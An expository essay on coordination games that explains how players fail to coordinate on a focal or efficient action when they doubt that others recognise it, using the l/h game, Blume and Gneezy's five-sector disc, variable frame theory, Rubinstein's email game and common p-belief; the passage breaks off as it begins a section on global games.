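# Coordination failure when players doubt that others recognise the best action: first-order and higher-order beliefs

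## Recognising the best action while doubting that others do

A coordination game is a situation in which people do well only if their choices match. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) gave an often-borrowed example. A man and his wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place, so each must guess where the other will go. Both want to meet, but the store has many possible meeting places, and each is a good choice only if the other person chooses it too. Schelling observed that couples often succeed because one place seems so obvious to each of them that each is sure the other finds it obvious. He called such a solution a focal point.

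Two players may fail to coordinate even when they have identical interests, know what every outcome is worth, and have each noticed the action that would serve both of them best. One of them may doubt that the other has noticed it, or doubt that the other expects her to have noticed it.

### Games, equilibria and what players notice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as consisting of some players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, use the simplest kind, the pure coordination game. Two players have the same list of actions, and both receive the same amount if they choose the same action and nothing if they don't.

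A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if each player's action is a best reply to the other's. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) explain in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* that each player would then stick to her action even if she knew the other's. Every match in a pure coordination game is an equilibrium, including matches with low payoffs. The efficient action is the one whose match has the highest payoff, and the focal action is the one that stands out as the action to coordinate on. In what follows, they are the same action.

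A player *recognises* the best action when she notices that it is available and that it stands out as the best one to coordinate on. A player who does this is a recogniser, and one who doesn't is a non-recogniser. The experimental papers use the terms high-cognition and low-cognition players, which suggests a fixed trait, but a player can miss something on one turn and see it on the next.

Players can miss the best action even when the rules are public. *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) treats recognising the best action as an insight that players draw from information they already have. Players in the study choose a sector of a five-sector disc. Two plain facts about the disc together imply that one sector differs from the rest, but a player can know both facts without combining them.

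### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, even if they don't know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that she alone knows. If one student then says aloud that the instructor will be late again, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

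There are levels between everyone knowing a fact A and A being common knowledge. K¹(A) means that everyone knows A, and Kᵐ(A) means that everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A). Mutual knowledge of level *m* is Kᵐ(A), and common knowledge requires Kᵐ(A) for every *m*. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) reports three experiments with 802 participants, who had great trouble accepting that no finite number of levels amounts to common knowledge.

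If a fact is common knowledge among idealised reasoners, so is everything it implies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry proves. So if the rules are common knowledge and imply that one action stands out, it should also be common knowledge that this action stands out. Real players may fail to draw the inference, or they may draw it but doubt that their partners have. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, ruled out the second problem by assumption. In his account, people know that they share the same standards of reasoning and the same background information, so whoever reaches a conclusion knows that the others can reach it too.

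Schelling warned theorists against assuming that players see whatever the theorist sees. He wrote that sophisticated mathematical solutions might focus expectations "only if the players perceived each other to be mathematicians". Ordinary people lost on a circular plain may well walk to its centre to meet. An irregular piece of ground also has a centre of gravity, but only someone with mathematical training would expect to find a partner there. Training alone is not enough even for two mathematicians, so when Schelling puts them in the department store, he makes each of them "aware that both are aware that both are mathematicians".

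### A better action that some players miss

Külpmann and Khantadze reduce the problem to a game with two actions, *l* and *h*. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

| | He plays *l* | He plays *h* |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays *l*** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **She plays *h*** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose she thinks he will play *h* with probability *q*. Playing *h* then earns her 3*q* on average, and playing *l* earns her 1 − *q*. So *h* is at least as good when 3*q* ≥ 1 − *q*, which makes her switching threshold *q* = 1/4. For any two matching payoffs, the threshold is the smaller one divided by their sum. Here, she can think *l* three times as likely as *h* and still expect to earn as much from *h* as from *l*.

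Game theorists compare equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if everyone earns more in it, as both players do when they match on *h*. *Risk dominance* concerns safety, and in a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns more against a partner who is equally likely to take either. Against such a partner *h* earns 1.5 and *l* earns 0.5, so matching on *h* is also risk-dominant. The two standards can favour different equilibria. If *l* paid a sure 2 whatever the partner did, matching on *h* would still pay more, but *l* would be the better reply to a partner equally likely to take either action. In the game as it stands, neither standard gives anyone who sees both actions a reason to prefer *l*.

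Külpmann and Khantadze then hide *h* from some players. These non-recognisers do not know that *h* exists or that others can see it, so they play *l*, the only action they know of.

Such players change the expected payoffs even for someone who knows exactly how many there are. Let *p* be the share of recognisers, and let everyone who can see *h* know it. If all recognisers play *h*, each earns 3*p* on average, and one who switched to *l* would earn 1 − *p*. Playing *h* is therefore an equilibrium among recognisers from *p* = 1/4 upwards. It is payoff-dominant only above *p* = 1/3, because recognisers who all play *l* earn 1 for certain. Külpmann and Khantadze slightly overstate the case when they add that the equilibrium is payoff-dominant wherever it exists. Risk dominance requires a still larger share, since against recognisers who flip a coin, *h* earns more than *l* only above *p* = 1/2.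 With 40 per cent recognisers, *h* is the more rewarding plan but *l* is safer, so a cautious recogniser may play *l* without being mistaken about the other players.

### How two players miss the better outcome

Külpmann and Khantadze follow earlier experimenters in counting any outcome short of the best achievable one as coordination failure. Two recognisers who both play *l* get 1 each, so they have failed by this standard even though their actions match.

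The simplest way for coordination to fail is for a player not to see *h*. She then plays *l* whatever she thinks of her partner, so someone has to show her *h*, and reassuring her about him would not help.

Suppose she has seen *h* but doubts that he has. Her first-order belief is the probability *r* that he is a recogniser. A non-recogniser always plays *l*, so the probability *q* that he plays *h* is at most *r*, even if she expects every recogniser to play *h*. If *r* is 0.2, *q* is at most 0.2, which is below the threshold, so she plays *l*. This is a first-order failure. He may have seen *h* as clearly as she has. If he is equally pessimistic about her, they match on *l*, and neither learns that the other had seen the action worth 3.

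She may also be nearly certain that he has seen *h* and still play *l*, because she doubts that he believes she has seen it. A belief about his belief is a second-order belief, the lowest level of higher-order belief. Suppose she thinks he is 90 per cent likely to be a recogniser, but also thinks that four in five recognisers doubt their partners too much to risk *h*. She then estimates the probability that he plays *h* at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and she plays *l*. This is a higher-order failure. In Külpmann and Khantadze's version, her doubt is wrong. He is a recogniser and believes that she is one, but she thinks he believes she is not. If he has no other doubts, he plays *h*, she plays *l*, and both get nothing.

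The doubt can also arise at a higher level of belief. She may believe that he recognises *h* as the best action, and that he believes she does too, but think that he expects her to doubt him. He would then expect her to play *l* and play *l* himself, so she plays *l* as well. Külpmann and Khantadze hold that a bad belief at any level makes the player switch. They therefore question whether players would ever choose *h* without common knowledge, or at least common *p*-belief, a weaker condition that requires sufficiently high probabilities at every level instead of certainty. This argument assumes that players reason consistently through every level, and Külpmann and Khantadze consider it an empirical question whether people use such high-level beliefs. Only recognisers can have these doubts, since a non-recogniser doesn't know that there is anything for the other player to notice.

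### Two ladders of belief

These cases involve two separate hierarchies of belief, one about recognition and one about actions. The first consists of my beliefs about whether the other player has recognised *h*, whether he thinks I have, and whether he thinks that I think he has. The second consists of my beliefs about whether he will play *h*, whether he expects me to play it, and whether he expects me to expect it of him.

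The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common knowledge gives the example of a couple, Robert and Liz, who are searching for each other in a store with four floors. Both have noticed the second floor, but Robert should go there only if he is confident enough that Liz will, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. So each needs to be confident in the other's confidence, and this regress has no natural stopping point.

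What a player should do depends directly only on what she expects her opponent to do. Kadane and Larkey made the general point in 1982, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic game theory quotes. In a game played once, a player's other opinions are irrelevant to her choice once she has averaged them into her forecast of her opponent's behaviour. In the *l*/*h* game, that forecast is a single number, *q*, and her choice depends only on whether *q* reaches 1/4.

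Every failure that comes from belief therefore happens because a player has too little confidence that the other will take *h*. The labels "first-order" and "higher-order" identify the level of recognition at which that doubt began. An observer cannot tell this from her choice of *l* alone, and must find out separately whether she recognises *h* as the best action and whether she thinks he does.

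A player may expect *l* even without doubting that the other recognises *h*. Even if both players have seen *h* and this is common knowledge, matching on *l* is still an equilibrium, and a player who for any reason expects *l* should play *l*. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, discuss an example invented by the economist Lawrence Summers. Investors have each put $10 with a borrower, who goes bankrupt if even one of them withdraws. Those who stay in earn $1 if he remains solvent and lose their $10 if he goes bankrupt, while those who withdraw neither gain nor lose. Everyone can see that the best outcome is for all to stay in, but Summers did not expect this to happen, since someone would reason that someone else would be cautious. Staying in makes sense only if the chance that nobody else withdraws is at least 10/11, whereas playing *h* in the *l*/*h* game makes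 sense as long as the chance that the other player will choose *h* is at least 1/4.

### Uncertain payoffs and conflicting interests

Doubt about recognition differs from doubt about payoffs. Morris and Shin separate strategic uncertainty, which concerns what other people will do and believe, from structural uncertainty about the underlying facts, and they stress that strategic uncertainty can persist even when everyone knows the facts. A player who is unsure of *h*'s payoff can assign probabilities to the possible values, but a player who does not recognise *h* has no possibilities to assign them to. Halpern and Rêgo point out that John Harsanyi's standard method for analysing games with unknown features presupposes players who are aware of every possible move. In their basic model, the payoffs are common knowledge but awareness can vary. In one example, A and B are both aware of every move,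 but A believes with probability *p* that B has overlooked one of his own moves. If *p* is high enough, A ends the game at once instead of giving B a turn.

Conflict of interest is a separate obstacle to coordination. In Schelling's example, two people each choose heads or tails. Matching on heads pays one of them $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails reverses the amounts. Each prefers a different match, so a failure to match might come from both holding out for the $3.

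Mistaken beliefs about awareness can also combine with conflicting interests to produce a bad outcome. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) gives an example in which Alice and Bob both know every action in their game, but Alice does not realise that Bob knows about her third one. She expects him to aim for an outcome worth 3 to each of them, and she plans to use her third action to take 4 for herself and leave him with 0. Bob anticipates this and protects himself, so Alice ends up with 0 and Bob with 1, whereas the only equilibrium of the full game would have given them 2 each. Alice's mistake leads to this result because she can gain at Bob's expense. In the *l*/*h* game neither player can gain at the other's expense, so greed cannot explain why two players who both recognise *h* as best fail to coordinate on it.

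## How theory describes players who perceive the same game differently

The *l*/*h* game hides an action from some players but doesn't explain how anyone could miss an action in plain view. Everyone who looks at Blume and Gneezy's disc sees all five sectors and can point at any of them, but a non-recogniser has no thought that leads him to one particular sector. Some economists model this through the concepts players use to describe their options, and others through the differences players cannot put into shared words. The disc's design draws on both approaches.

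### Choosing by description

The Oxford economist Michael Bacharach set out variable frame theory in 1993. *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory* (Bacharach and Stahl, 1997) defines a frame as the set of characteristics, such as colour or shape, by which a player tells objects apart. Suppose the objects are a red cube and three balls, one blue, one yellow and one red. A player who thinks only about shape can choose the cube or pick a ball at random. She cannot deliberately choose the yellow ball, because she does not distinguish the balls by colour. *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (Bacharach and Bernasconi, 1997) summarises the theory as saying that people play their game rationally, but perception and other nonrational traits determine which game they play.

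Two players see a row of five bottles, one shaped like a slender hock bottle and four like broader claret bottles, and win a prize if they choose the same bottle. In standard theory, this game has five equally good equilibria, one for each bottle, and players have no reason to prefer any of them. A player who notices shape can choose the hock bottle, a random claret bottle, or a random bottle of either kind. If both players take the same option, they match with probability 1, 1/4 or 1/5 respectively. Both choosing the hock bottle is now the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and variable frame theory assumes that players choose it.

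The philosopher David Gauthier had tried a similar rewriting in 1975. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, recounts his example of two people who want to meet at one of two London stations, of which St Pancras is the more salient. Gauthier let each person either seek the salient station or pick one at random, which makes seeking it the better plan. Margaret Gilbert objected that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of avoiding it, and two people who both avoid it are just as sure to meet. Her objection doesn't apply to the bottles, because players who both avoid the hock bottle still have four others to choose from.

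If every bottle also has its own colour, two players who both choose the blue one are certain to match, and the same is true of every other colour. Bacharach rules out these solutions by a principle called symmetry disqualification. Each colour picks out one bottle, and nothing makes players more likely to choose blue than green. Shape divides the bottles unevenly, so choosing the hock bottle remains a solution. Bacharach and Stahl concede that experiments give little support to either this principle or payoff dominance. They note that risk dominance often prevails over payoff dominance in games where interests partly conflict.

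### When an obvious option competes with a unique one

Variable frame theory also restricts what players can believe about each other. Under its No Refinement principle, a player can believe that her partner has noticed a characteristic, such as shape, only if she has noticed it herself. A player who has noticed shape can imagine both partners who have noticed it and partners who haven't, but a player who hasn't cannot even wonder whether her partner has, since wondering would bring shape to mind.

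In the bottle game, this second player's doubts give her no reason to avoid the hock bottle. Let *v* be the probability that her partner has noticed shape, and suppose that everyone who notices it chooses the hock bottle and everyone else picks at random. If she chooses the hock bottle, she wins with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)/5. If she picks at random, she wins with probability 1/5, so the hock bottle is better whenever *v* is above zero. A partner who has missed the shapes is equally likely to match her whatever she chooses. Doubt about whether her partner has noticed shape can deter her only if players who miss it tend to choose some other option.

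Janssen describes an example of Bacharach's in which players perceive the same game differently. Two players try to choose the same block from ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. Everyone sees the colours, but a player notices the grain only with probability *v*, which Bacharach calls its availability. Players who miss the grain choose yellow, because two people picking from two yellow blocks match half the time, while two people picking from eight red ones match one time in eight. If everyone who notices the grain chooses the wavy block, each of them wins with probability *v*. If they all choose yellow, each wins with probability 1/2, so the wavy block is the better choice for them only if *v* exceeds 1/2.

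Janssen concludes from this analysis that coordination can fail because one player misses the grain, or because both notice it but differ over how likely the other is to have noticed it. A player who takes a yellow block may be in either position. Janssen therefore warns that the theory can rationalise almost any choice unless researchers measure availability separately from the choices they want to explain.

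The basic theory largely rules out misplaced pessimism because it assumes that each player's beliefs match the true proportions of the frames she can imagine, rescaled to add up to one. Bacharach and Stahl relax this by letting a player who has noticed something overestimate how many others have noticed it. The theory also takes the frames as given, whereas *Learning frames* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2021) models players who learn from their winnings which frame to use.

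### Players who lack shared names

Other work considers players who can each tell their options apart privately but have no shared names for them. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) study players with identical preferences who face the same coordination problem repeatedly. Uncertainty about how a partner will respond limits how closely these players can align their choices. Suppose there are three options with no distinguishing features. "Both take the first one" describes an equilibrium, but the players have no shared idea of which option is first. Each can only pick at random, so they match one time in three.

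Economists call a strategy *attainable* if it makes no distinction between options that the players cannot tell apart in their common language. The best attainable strategy is the one that gives the highest payoff when both players follow it. This strategy shows how well players could do with the language they have, which is a fairer standard than the best outcome in the payoff table.

Past play can add to that language. Once two players have matched on one of the three options, each can think of it as "the one we both took" and return to it. This is how precedents become focal points in Haller and Crawford's examples. Janssen points out that a precedent helps less when there are only two options, because both players could equally well tacitly agree to switch to the other one.

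Blume's *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language* considers players who share some structure but lack a common name for everything. If the structure is common knowledge, they can use it to form descriptions that neither has used before. For example, two people who both know that some objects are black and others white, and that the objects stand in a circle, can each arrive at "the white one between two black ones" without having spoken to each other.

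Sugden (1995), in *A Theory of Focal Points*, treats players' descriptions of a game as partly random. The game has a strategic structure, and each player also has a private description in which labels identify the strategies. A player chooses a rule that selects a label for every description she might receive, and Sugden looks for the rule that serves the players best if both adopt it. For example, two players might see the same three boxes on separate screens, each with a star on one box. If the stars are on the same box nine times in ten, players who both choose the starred box match nine times in ten. If each screen places its star independently, they match one time in three, the same as if they picked at random. Blume and Gneezy note that, on Sugden's account, a common culture often makes one rule the best, because some labels come up much more often than others.

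Sugden's players know how the labels arise, but not which labels their partners have received. A player who doubts that her partner's star is on the same box can therefore list everything he might be seeing. A non-recogniser in Bacharach's theory cannot make such a list, because it would include a description that has never occurred to him.

### The five-sector disc

Blume and Gneezy's disc has five equal sectors, two black and three white. One white sector, called the *distinct sector*, lies between the two black ones, and the other two white sectors lie side by side. Two players each choose a sector without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same sector, both win a fixed prize, and otherwise neither wins anything.

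The disc has two layers and looks the same from both sides. An experimenter marks the first player's choice with a sticker between the layers, where neither player can see it. The second player then sees the disc in a random orientation. Each sector is equally likely to be at the bottom and each side is equally likely to face her, but the order of the sectors around the circle never changes.

Random rotation makes descriptions such as "the top sector" useless, and random flipping does the same to "clockwise". Without the flip, a player could aim for the black sector clockwise from the distinct one, and every sector would have its own description. With both rotation and flipping, a recogniser has three sensible choices: the distinct sector, one of the two black sectors, or one of the two adjacent white sectors.

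Blume and Gneezy describe this using symmetries, which are rearrangements that leave some feature of the disc unchanged. Ten rearrangements preserve the circular order, since the disc has five rotations on each of its two sides. Twelve preserve the colours, because the two black sectors can swap places and the three white ones can take any of six orders. Only two preserve both. One leaves every sector in place, and the other flips the disc about a line through the distinct sector. The flip swaps the two black sectors and swaps the other two white sectors, but the distinct sector stays in place. A recogniser has in effect combined the two features, whereas a non-recogniser uses only colour and so treats all three white sectors as interchangeable.

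If both players use the same rule and it leaves *n* sectors that they cannot tell apart, the second player hits the first player's sector with probability 1/*n*.

| Rule that both players follow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Choose the distinct sector | 1 |
| Pick a black sector | 1/2 |
| Pick one of the two adjacent white sectors | 1/2 |
| Pick any white sector, as a non-recogniser would | 1/3 |
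| Pick any sector | 1/5 |

Suppose a recogniser thinks that her partner will choose the distinct sector with probability *q* and will otherwise pick a black one. If she chooses the distinct sector, she matches him with probability *q*. If she chooses a black sector, she matches him with probability (1 − *q*)/2, because even if he picks black, she has only an even chance of picking the same sector. These probabilities are equal at *q* = 1/3, which is her switching threshold. She should choose the distinct sector unless she thinks he is more than twice as likely to pick black as to pick the distinct sector.

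The threshold falls if her partner might also choose one of the other white sectors. If he picks black with probability *b*, the distinct sector is better whenever *q* exceeds *b*/2. For example, if *b* is 0.5, a *q* of 0.3 is enough.

Külpmann and Khantadze, who use the same disc, put the threshold as high as 1/2 for very risk-averse players. Under standard expected-utility theory, however, risk aversion makes no difference to this choice. Every sector leads either to the full prize or to nothing, so even a very risk-averse player should choose the option more likely to win.

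### Solving the disc from the lowest type upwards

Blume and Gneezy begin with the non-recognisers, who see black sectors and white sectors and assume that everyone else sees the same. Two such players match with probability 1/2 on black and 1/3 on white, so they pick black. The number of recognisers does not affect their choice, because they do not imagine that there are any.

Recognisers take it as given that non-recognisers pick black. Let *p* be the share of recognisers. Each recogniser wins with probability *p* if all recognisers choose the distinct sector, and with probability 1/2 if they all pick black. Blume and Gneezy assume that recognisers choose the strategy that is jointly best for them, which is the distinct sector if *p* is above 1/2 and black if it is below.

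As in the *l*/*h* game, an equilibrium requires fewer recognisers than that. On the disc, it is an equilibrium for recognisers to choose the distinct sector from *p* = 1/3 upwards, although below *p* = 1/2 they would all do better on black. Again, *p* must be higher for the distinct sector to be the safer choice. Against recognisers who are equally likely to choose the distinct sector or a black one, the distinct sector wins with probability *p*/2 and black with probability (1 − *p*)/2 + *p*/4, so the distinct sector is better only above *p* = 2/3.

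Bacharach defines a solution as a combination of strategies, one for each type, such that no other permissible combination would make any one type better off. Blume and Gneezy show that the disc may have no such solution. When recognisers are numerous, they would like non-recognisers to pick white at random, because a third of those picks would land on the distinct sector, but non-recognisers, as they see the game, do better by picking black. Working from the bottom up instead, by settling the non-recognisers' choice first, removes the conflict. Blume and Gneezy observe that the solutions in Bacharach's own examples also fit this procedure.

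Blume and Gneezy also let recognisers disagree about how common recognisers are. Those who think recognisers are common choose the distinct sector, while those who think they are rare pick black even though they have noticed the distinct sector. The theory therefore allows for first-order failure. It also predicts that more people will choose the distinct sector when they play against themselves than when they play with a partner, which Blume and Gneezy then tested.

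This solution does not allow for higher-order failure, as Külpmann and Khantadze point out, but disagreement among recognisers gives them good reason for higher-order doubts. Suppose a recogniser thinks that 60 per cent of players are recognisers. By the joint standard she should choose the distinct sector. But if she also thinks that half the recognisers are too pessimistic to choose it, she puts *q* at 0.3. She expects the other 70 per cent to pick black, which gives her a 0.35 chance of winning there, so she picks black too.

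### What a non-recogniser cannot know

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a general theory of games with unawareness, in which some players have a richer vocabulary than others for describing the world. Blume and Gneezy compare it with their own approach. In both, players with a poorer vocabulary do not conceive of players with a richer one, and solutions extend from lower levels of awareness to higher ones. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper call this the "tyranny of the unaware". The term fits the disc, where the non-recognisers settle on black without considering anyone else and the recognisers have to adapt to them. The disc differs from Feinberg's example of Alice and Bob, in which a player misjudges what the other is aware of, because a player on the disc can be unaware of one of his own options.

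The theory makes the strong assumption that non-recognisers never imagine anyone seeing more than they do. This holds almost by definition for a characteristic such as shape, since nobody can suspect others of thinking about shape without thinking about it himself. But players have to work out which sector is distinct, and a person can suspect that cleverer people have worked out something he has missed. Blume and Gneezy accept that players with this suspicion could exist but say, following Bacharach, that they would make no substantial difference in a game played once.

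On the disc, this is right unless the player is quite optimistic that others will choose the special sector. Suppose he suspects that one white sector is special but can't tell which. If others choose it with probability *s* and otherwise pick black, a random white sector wins with probability *s*/3 and a black one with probability (1 − *s*)/2. White is the better choice only if *s* exceeds 3/5, whereas for a player who could identify the sector, *s* would only need to exceed 1/3.

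Theorists usually keep games with different types of player manageable by assuming that the differences between types are common knowledge. Here that assumption leads to a paradox. Let *D* be the fact that a particular sector, the white one between the two black ones, is distinct. A non-recogniser does not know *D*. For his condition to be common knowledge, he would have to know the statement "*D* is true and I do not know it". But to know that statement he must know *D*, which makes its second half false. Blume and Gneezy note that he could, without contradiction, know that some sector is distinct and that other people may know which.

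Recognisers face no such obstacle, so they can have common knowledge among themselves of how many recognisers there are. Külpmann and Khantadze assume this common knowledge in their game's benchmark, then drop the assumption to study doubt. In their formal model, a non-recogniser gives no probability to his partner being a recogniser, and the same holds at every higher level of his beliefs. A recogniser's chain of beliefs therefore stops as soon as it reaches a non-recogniser. Her partner's beliefs about her matter only if she thinks he may have recognised the distinct sector, because a partner who missed it will pick black regardless.

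## When a doubt about beliefs is enough to stop coordination

A recogniser's choice on the disc depends on *r*, the probability that her partner is also a recogniser, and *a*, the probability that he will choose the distinct sector if he has recognised it. If everyone who avoids the distinct sector picks black, she expects him to choose the distinct sector with probability *q* = *r* × *a*, and choosing it is in her interest only if *q* is at least 1/3.

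Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.4. The distinct sector then wins with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and black wins with probability 0.34. She picks black, although she is fairly sure that he has seen what she has. If *a* is low because she thinks recognisers doubt their partners, the failure comes from higher-order beliefs. If *r* is 0.58, the share of recognisers that Külpmann and Khantadze found among their participants, *a* must be at least about 0.575 for her to pick the distinct sector.

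The number *a* combines everything above the first level: what he believes about her, what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Theorists have studied how doubts at those levels affect behaviour, but the doubts are usually about payoffs. Their arguments start from a player who takes the safe action because her payoffs make it best, whatever she expects others to do. On the disc, the non-recogniser plays this role because he picks black whatever recognisers do.

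### Messages that may not arrive

In Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*, two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) gives a version with a safe action. For example, the safe action might always have a payoff of 2, while the risky action has a payoff of 3 if both players take it in good conditions and 0 otherwise. The switching threshold for the risky action in good conditions is then 2/3.

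Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and one player learns which they are. If they are good, the players' computers automatically exchange emails: hers sends a message, the other player's confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

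The argument starts with bad conditions and works upwards:

1. In bad conditions, she plays safe.
2. If he has received nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.5) or they are good and her message vanished (0.05). He thinks there is only a one in eleven chance that conditions are good, so he plays safe.
3. If conditions are good but she has received no confirmation, either her message vanished (0.1) or his confirmation did (0.09). She puts the chance that he received nothing at 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. In that case he plays safe, so the chance that he takes the risk is at most 0.474. She needs 2/3, so she plays safe.
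4. If he has received her message but no reply to his confirmation, he faces the same odds. The chance that his confirmation vanished is 0.526, and she then plays safe for the reason in step 3. So he plays safe too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. After fifty, both players know that conditions are good, and each knows that the other knows, through dozens of levels. They still play safe and get 2 each instead of 3. If conditions had been common knowledge, they could have taken the risk together. *Faulty Communication* extends the result beyond the two-computer set-up to more realistic timing and to groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

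On the disc, the messages can report recognition instead. Suppose he has recognised the distinct sector and thinks there is a 0.58 chance that she has. If she has, her computer emails his, and the exchange runs as before. If he receives nothing, he lowers the chance that she is a recogniser to 0.12 and picks black. If she is a recogniser and receives no confirmation, she again thinks there is a 0.474 chance that her message arrived. But the disc's threshold is only 1/3, so she can choose the distinct sector as long as he does so whenever he hears from her. He can, because her message proves that she is a recogniser.

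The doubt therefore stops after one step. It could spread further only if more than half of all messages were lost. Külpmann and Khantadze take Rubinstein's result to suggest that players on the disc will choose the safer action, but his argument requires a threshold of roughly one half or more. Both players picking black is still an equilibrium on the disc, though the missing messages don't force them to pick it.

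### How much confidence is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with a minimum probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on. This *p* is not the share of recognisers. The disc requires common 1/3-belief that both players are recognisers.

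Monderer and Samet showed that common *p*-belief can be established by checking a condition on a single event, rather than infinitely many levels of belief. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, every player gives it a probability of at least *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief when some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone gives the fact a probability of at least *p*.

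On the disc, this means a group of recognisers, each of whom thinks it at least 1/3 likely that her partner belongs to the group. If everyone in the group chooses the distinct sector, each member has a good enough reason to do so, and she needs to estimate only that one probability. The condition is also necessary, because in any equilibrium the people who choose the distinct sector must each think it at least 1/3 likely that their partner will choose it, so they form such a group.

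In the email version of the disc, she is in the circle whenever she is a recogniser, and he is in it whenever her first message has arrived. The least confident member is a woman who has received no confirmation, and she still assigns a probability of 0.474 to his being in the circle. In the version with payoffs, members would need to be 2/3 confident, so no circle can form.

### Does one belief below a third spoil everything?

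Külpmann and Khantadze expect a recogniser to pick black if a belief below 1/3 occurs "anywhere in her complete hierarchy", and to choose the distinct sector otherwise. They equate such a belief with a lack of common 1/3-belief. They are right about first-order beliefs. If she thinks it less than 1/3 likely that the other player is a recogniser, no higher-order belief can make the distinct sector her better choice.

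At higher levels, whether a doubt is enough to stop coordination depends on what counts as a belief in her hierarchy. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and she thinks that one recogniser in ten is too pessimistic about partners to choose the distinct sector. Her hierarchy now includes a belief below 1/3, because she is considering a partner who holds one. But if the other nine choose the distinct sector, *q* is 0.72, so she should choose it too. Black would be the better choice only if she thought that more than 58 per cent of recognisers were pessimists.

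Külpmann and Khantadze's formal model records a single number at each level of belief, but averaging a player's beliefs into one number can also mislead. Suppose she is certain that he is a recogniser, but thinks he is equally likely to put the chance that she is one at 0.55 or at 0.05. The average is 0.3, which is below 1/3. Yet if he has no further doubts, he chooses the distinct sector only if he puts the chance at 0.55, so *q* is 0.5 and she should choose it too. Now suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he is certain she is a recogniser and a 0.7 chance that he puts the chance at 0.3. The average rises to 0.51, but *q* is at most 0.3, so she should pick black.

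The pair of numbers this section began with, 0.8 and 0.4, raises the opposite problem. Both are above 1/3, but she still picks black because 0.4 is the chance that he will act *if* he is a recogniser. The chance that he is a recogniser *and* is confident enough about her has to reach 1/3, where "confident enough" is defined the same way one level up. Stated that way, Külpmann and Khantadze's rule works: a failure at any level means black, provided that both players reason through all the levels below it.

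Even a list of sufficiently strong beliefs can fall short of common *p*-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) defines *iterated p-belief* as the case in which each player assigns probability at least *p* to the fact, at least *p* to the other player doing so, at least *p* to the other player assigning at least *p* to her doing so, and so on. Common *p*-belief also requires players to be confident that all these conditions hold at the same time.

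In Morris's example, a player believes a claim if they give it a probability of at least 0.6. The first player cannot tell three equally likely situations apart. The second player believes the fact in two of them, and believes that the first player believes it in a different two. The first player therefore gives each of these claims about the second player a probability of 2/3, but gives only 1/3 to both being true. Every belief on the list meets the 0.6 minimum when taken separately, but common 0.6-belief fails because it requires the first player to give at least 0.6 to both claims being true together.

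For a threshold as low as the disc's, the gap is usually small. If players start from the same probabilities and every belief on the list reaches 1/3 at least 95 per cent of the time, Morris's result implies that common 1/3-belief holds at least 90 per cent of the time. On a particular occasion, every belief on the list can still reach 1/3 without common 1/3-belief holding.

The second half of Külpmann and Khantadze's rule, that she otherwise chooses the distinct sector, holds only if recognisers pick the better of the two equilibria, because matching on black remains an equilibrium even with common 1/3-belief.

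### When recognisers agree on how many there are

Now suppose that the share *p* of recognisers is common knowledge among recognisers. Every recogniser's *r* then equals *p*, and the only open question is what other recognisers will do. Assuming non-recognisers always pick black, a recogniser's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Other recognisers choose the distinct sector | Other recognisers pick black |
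|---|---|---|
| **She chooses the distinct sector** | *p* | 0 |
| **She picks black** | (1 − *p*)/2 | 1/2 |

As before, recognisers have an equilibrium on the distinct sector when *p* is at least 1/3, but it is risk-dominant only when *p* is above 2/3. Between these values, black is risk-dominant. For example, at *p* = 0.58, if recognisers are equally likely to choose the distinct sector or black, the distinct sector wins with probability 0.29 and black with probability 0.355.

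Külpmann and Khantadze give a different lower limit for the middle region. Their formula divides the lower matching payoff by the higher one, which gives 1/2 on the disc. According to their own payoff table, it should divide the lower payoff by the sum of the two, which gives 1/3. The distinct sector becomes payoff-dominant at 1/2, so they seem to have confused the condition for payoff dominance with the condition for existence. Their upper limit of 2/3 is correct. A share of 0.58 falls in the middle region with either lower limit, so the error doesn't affect their prediction for the experiment.

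### How a small doubt spreads

In the middle region, the distinct sector survives because recognisers agree on *p*, and it may not survive if they disagree even slightly. The argument comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), which studies games in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error.

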